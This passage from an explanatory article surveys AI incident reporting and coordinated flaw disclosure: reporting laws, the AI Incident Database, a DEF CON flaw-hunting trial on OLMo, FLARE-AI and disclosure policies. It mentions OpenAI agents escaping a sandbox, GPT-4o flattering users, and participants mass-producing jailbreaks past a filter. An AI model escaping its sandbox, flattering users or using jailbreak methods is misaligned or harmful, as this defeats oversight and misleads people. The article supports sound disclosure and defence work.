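| By when | Within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| In December 2026 | Not yet operating in practice | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

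The EU's duty for high-risk systems would matter most for the discrimination that concerns Galinkin. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, neither law effectively requires the maker of a biased hiring tool to report the bias. The GPT-4o update came before any of these duties applied. A similar update today would probably not trigger them either unless it led to a serious injury or another listed harm.

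Even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's AI law, SB 53. A state emergency official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agents had caused no death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale the law describes, and the law's provision on deceptive models excludes some behavior during safety evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also emphasizes this exclusion. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, responded by asking the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The EU's position is less clear, because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

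The public may learn little from the incident reports that California requires companies to file, because the law exempts them from public-records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The state can penalize large developers that fail to report by up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These penalties are a stronger incentive to report than anything in Galinkin's procedure, but they do little to help other developers learn from the failure.

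### Learning from the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection launched in 2020, is meant to provide that shared learning without legal force. Its founders took inspiration from aviation, where public records of accidents help the industry avoid repeating them. Volunteers submit news reports about AI failures, and since 2023 editors have also marked official responses from the companies involved.

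Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had marked 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the rest were reactions from other people or comments that companies gave when journalists or regulators asked. The five official statements promised improvement but gave too little technical detail for other developers to learn much. No company appeared to have submitted any of the responses directly to the database.

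Knowing whom to blame for an incident did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, were overrepresented among those with responses because victims and lawmakers reacted to them.

Richards and colleagues' results show that companies rarely use the database to explain a failure recorded there. They do not show that companies almost never learn from failures, because the database relies on English-language news and a company can fix a system without telling anyone. Richards and colleagues also downloaded their data in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update.

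Researchers have made more use of the database. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm, from deliberate misuse to failures of human oversight. The database held more than 1,200 incidents by then. Such work could help a team decide which harms to consider during harm modeling, but news reports seldom contain the logs and design details needed to find a root cause.

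Better evidence makes a large difference. Richards and colleagues point to Carl Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones as well as technical faults. He could do so because public investigators had examined the crash and published their findings.

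## Reporting flaws found by outsiders

Galinkin expects developers to learn about some harms through bias bounties, news reports and users' complaints, but he does not say where an outsider should send a report, how soon the developer must answer, or when the outsider may publish. The omission is odd in a paper about lessons from information security, because security researchers had spent decades working out these questions.

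### Disclosure in software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it before making it public. Suppose a researcher finds a browser bug that exposes saved passwords. She tells the browser's maker how to reproduce it, and they agree on a publication date. The company confirms the bug and releases a fix. She and the company then publish an account, together or separately, that tells users how to protect themselves. If the company ignores her, she can ask a coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, or publish anyway.

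The deadline is a compromise between publishing at once, which would reveal an unfixed bug to attackers, and waiting indefinitely, which would let the company leave it unfixed.

Developers also have obligations to the people who report flaws. Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, describes the bargain in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). The reporter offers a valuable discovery and keeps it secret for a while. In return, the developers acknowledge the report quickly, investigate it, keep the reporter informed and give them credit. They also promise, at least implicitly, not to take legal action, which companies used to threaten often. Many companies also pay a bounty.

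### Eighty papers without a disclosure statement

Three years later, Galinkin co-authored *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent et al., 2025), which examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending natural language processing (NLP) systems. None of those papers reported carrying out coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics.

Lent and colleagues built their sample by searching the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", then picking out the relevant papers by hand. They left out preprints and looked only at NLP venues, although disclosure is probably more common at security conferences. They estimate that their sample includes about 35% of the relevant papers at the main NLP venues from 2020 to 2024.

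The zero is also less damning than it looks. Many of the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or old public ones such as Google's BERT, so there was often no current product to fix. Others may have told a company without mentioning it in print. It is harder to excuse those who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, without saying whether they had warned anyone. Lent and colleagues cite a Rapid7 report that attackers had exploited more than half of one set of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

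Lent and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the idea of considering harm throughout a project, and they apply it to research instead of products. They go further than that paper on disclosure, advising researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to state in their own paper that they did so. For example, they praise a team led by Nicholas Carlini that found a way to steal part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. This advice covers what outsiders should do in the missing procedure, but not what developers should do.

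### Why the software model fits AI imperfectly

A software company can usually fix a bug by changing some code. A flaw in an AI model may come from its training data, and fixing it may require expensive retraining. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The dataset's creators took it offline, but developers had already trained models on it and had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk that the models would produce illegal images.

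Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another difficulty. The organization that released a model may no longer maintain it and cannot force people to replace their copies. Lent and colleagues suggest making a best effort, such as emailing the model's creators or posting a notice on the platform that hosts it. But a public notice gives up the secrecy that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide.

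The same flaw may also affect many models, since developers often use similar data and designs. A researcher who finds a trick that works on 20 companies' models would have to discuss it with each company separately. NLP researchers like to test as many models as they can, and although software can automate the tests, it can't automate these discussions.

The hardest problem is deciding what deserves a report. Everyone expects an AI system to make some mistakes, so a developer learns almost nothing from a report that a spam filter missed one email, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Other examples are less clear. Lawyers have submitted court papers citing cases that a language model had invented. Nobody attacked the model, and its makers knew that it sometimes made things up, yet clients and courts were harmed.

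Companies disagree about where to draw the line. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 96 (36%) gave outsiders no established way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related problems in their policies. Companies that did address such problems tended to accept reports that resembled ordinary security bugs and to turn away complaints about a model's answers:

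| Type of problem | How often policies accept reports of it |
|---|---:|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal, such as unauthorized access to data | 91% |
| Model extraction: copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Adversarial examples: inputs altered so that a model misreads them | 80% |
| Prompt injection: instructions planted in text that a model processes | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking: getting a model to ignore its safety rules | 27% |
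| Hallucination: false statements presented as fact | 17% |

Representational harm, one of Galinkin's two main kinds of harm, would usually count as harmful output. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned the safety of a model's content. The problems that most often reach the news are therefore among those that companies are least willing to hear about from outsiders. Piao and colleagues chose the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner, so these figures do not cover volunteer projects.

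### Coordinated flaw disclosure

One way to decide what counts as a flaw is to judge each model against its developer's own claims. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer publishes a model card that states the model's purpose, its expected performance and the known problems the developer does not plan to fix. An outsider then submits example inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card.

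The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and decides whether the problem is in scope. If the developer rejects the report, the outsider can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data. If the report is accepted, the developer keeps the examples and tests later versions of the model on them, because a flaw can return when a model changes.

The panel is useful because either side can mislead with statistics. Someone who sends 1,000 prompts to a model that fails 1% of the time will get about ten failures, and showing only those ten would make the model look broken. A developer could also dismiss a real pattern as a few expected errors, and outsiders would have no data to prove otherwise.

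The card is the weak point, because the less a developer promises in it, the fewer problems count as flaws. Suppose the maker of the malware filter discussed earlier promises to wrongly block no more than 0.5% of legitimate visits. The filter meets that limit with an overall rate of 0.39%, even though it wrongly blocks 4% of visits to Chinese-language sites. An outsider could report this as a flaw only if the developer had also promised a maximum rate for each language or equal treatment across languages.

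Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If many people use a model for something its card does not mention, that use would come into scope. The panel could also recommend publishing a serious problem that remains out of scope. But nobody has agreed on how common a use must be to qualify, and the proposal does not legally require developers to write a demanding card or accept the panel's rulings.

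### The trial at DEF CON

The idea had a substantial trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, the filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. The organizers had deliberately made claims in the model card that the system could not meet. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

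The judges sent most reports back at the first stage. Many participants were used to security work, where a single successful attack proves that a bug exists, so they submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The judges wanted evidence of a pattern. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and kept the $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the smaller prize for jailbreaks.

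The compromise did help some people learn. One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and grew frustrated when the judges rejected them. After several conversations with the judges, he produced broader evidence and received $2,350. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

The reports also exposed a mistake in how the organizers had connected the two components. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and testing either component alone might have missed it. The mistake is good evidence for Galinkin's rule about testing the whole system.

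The trial shows that people new to this kind of reporting can learn it quickly with help from judges in the same room. It tested the full proposal less well. The judges came from OLMo's own safety program and its collaborators, and other people were available to help participants argue their case, so the event did not show how a fully independent panel would work. The judges also decided on changes to OLMo's documentation, which is much easier than retraining a model before a deadline.

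### Protecting reporters and reaching every company

Researchers may be afraid to report flaws even if they expect a fair hearing, because many AI companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which a careful test may require. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a 2025 proposal in which 34 authors ask companies to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the proposal would also protect these researchers from punitive account bans, which stop them from testing a model by cutting off their access.

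Longpre and Appel also recommend a standard report. It would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it would include how often the bad output appears. Companies would pay bounties for safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security bugs, and let people report anonymously. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data providers, developers and the platforms that host models.

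The coordination center was still an idea in April 2025, when its proposers were discussing a pilot with possible partners. Legal protection for researchers also remains incomplete. Lent and colleagues point out that American prosecutors have followed guidelines since 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers, but the guidelines are not law and a company can still sue.

Recent state laws have not filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on the most advanced AI models, four of which are now law. The bills create no offense for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses such a model. Disclose.io's concern differs slightly from Longpre and Appel's. A developer required to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may refuse to let its model help anyone with security work, including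 people with permission to test a system. Disclose.io calls this an inference, since the laws do not require such refusals.

Some of the same researchers have since built a tool for the standard report, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the number of fields on a form ranged from seven to 53. People reporting a flaw that affected several companies often had to enter much the same information into several forms. Many AI researchers did not know that the companies' own reporting channels existed.

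FLARE-AI leaves the existing systems in place and connects them through a single form. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it asks only relevant questions. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the report or send it to chosen companies, security agencies and incident databases.

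This does much of the routing that the proposed coordination center would do, without requiring a new institution. But sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking an unfixed flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A reporter may sensibly start with the few companies that can act.

FLARE-AI has a working demonstration online, and several organizations have committed to receiving its reports. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool also cannot make a company read a report or fix the flaw.

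### When secrecy does not help

All these proposals need a rule for how long a flaw should stay private. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has different rules for different kinds of flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, treats a problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. This category includes the most serious jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before going public, unless the two agree on a longer period.

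Most other problems are "behavioral flaws", such as sycophancy, deception or hate speech. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public. For the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, immediate publicity would probably have been better. Attackers would have gained little from learning that the model flattered people, and users would have known to distrust its praise.

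Transluce's approach is better than applying the software rule to everything, though it leaves developers unsure what to expect. A dangerous weakness with no known fix does not meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, so it gets no standard waiting period. Transluce can still withhold details that would mainly help attackers.

The policy also gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, because Transluce may decline to give advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbor or has a pattern of retaliation. Unlike the coordination center, this policy is in force, but it covers only Transluce's own work, and confidentiality agreements with developers can override it.

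### Shorter deadlines for software bugs

AI researchers are adapting coordinated disclosure to AI systems. AI is also changing how disclosure works for ordinary software, because language models can now find many bugs in it. A programmer can usually fix these bugs by editing the code, unlike flaws in the models themselves.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced shorter deadlines for the bugs it reports to other organizations. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes, which apply to reports made from January 1, 2027:

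| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deadline for high- and critical-severity bugs | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other bugs | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before involving a coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a fix before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for bugs already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

The old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Anthropic believes neither is true anymore. The second assumption matters because the risk of rediscovery grows with time. If a bug had a hypothetical 1% chance of rediscovery each day, the chance of someone else finding it would be about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, though it gives no rate.

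A shorter deadline helps only if the maintainers can meet it. Anthropic had reported some serious bugs more than 90 days earlier without publishing them, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. It promises to include a patch or a temporary fix with its reports where possible, and to agree on longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure.

Valsorda goes further and argues that the old bargain is no longer justified, because maintainers and attackers can both use language models to find much the same bugs. Maintainers therefore learn less from a private report, and keeping it secret protects users less. What maintainers now lack is time to work out which reported bugs are real. He had thought the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, went too far when they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, but he could no longer find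 a good argument against their decision.

His argument is strongest for code that anyone can scan. It may also apply to jailbreaks that automated tools can find, although retraining a model could take longer than Anthropic's new 30-day limit. It applies much less well to the complaints that Galinkin had in mind. Those still depend on things that the people affected know and the developer does not, for example that a hiring tool rejected a particular applicant unfairly, or that a filter blocked the news site someone's family relies on. A language model cannot discover these things by searching public code for bugs.
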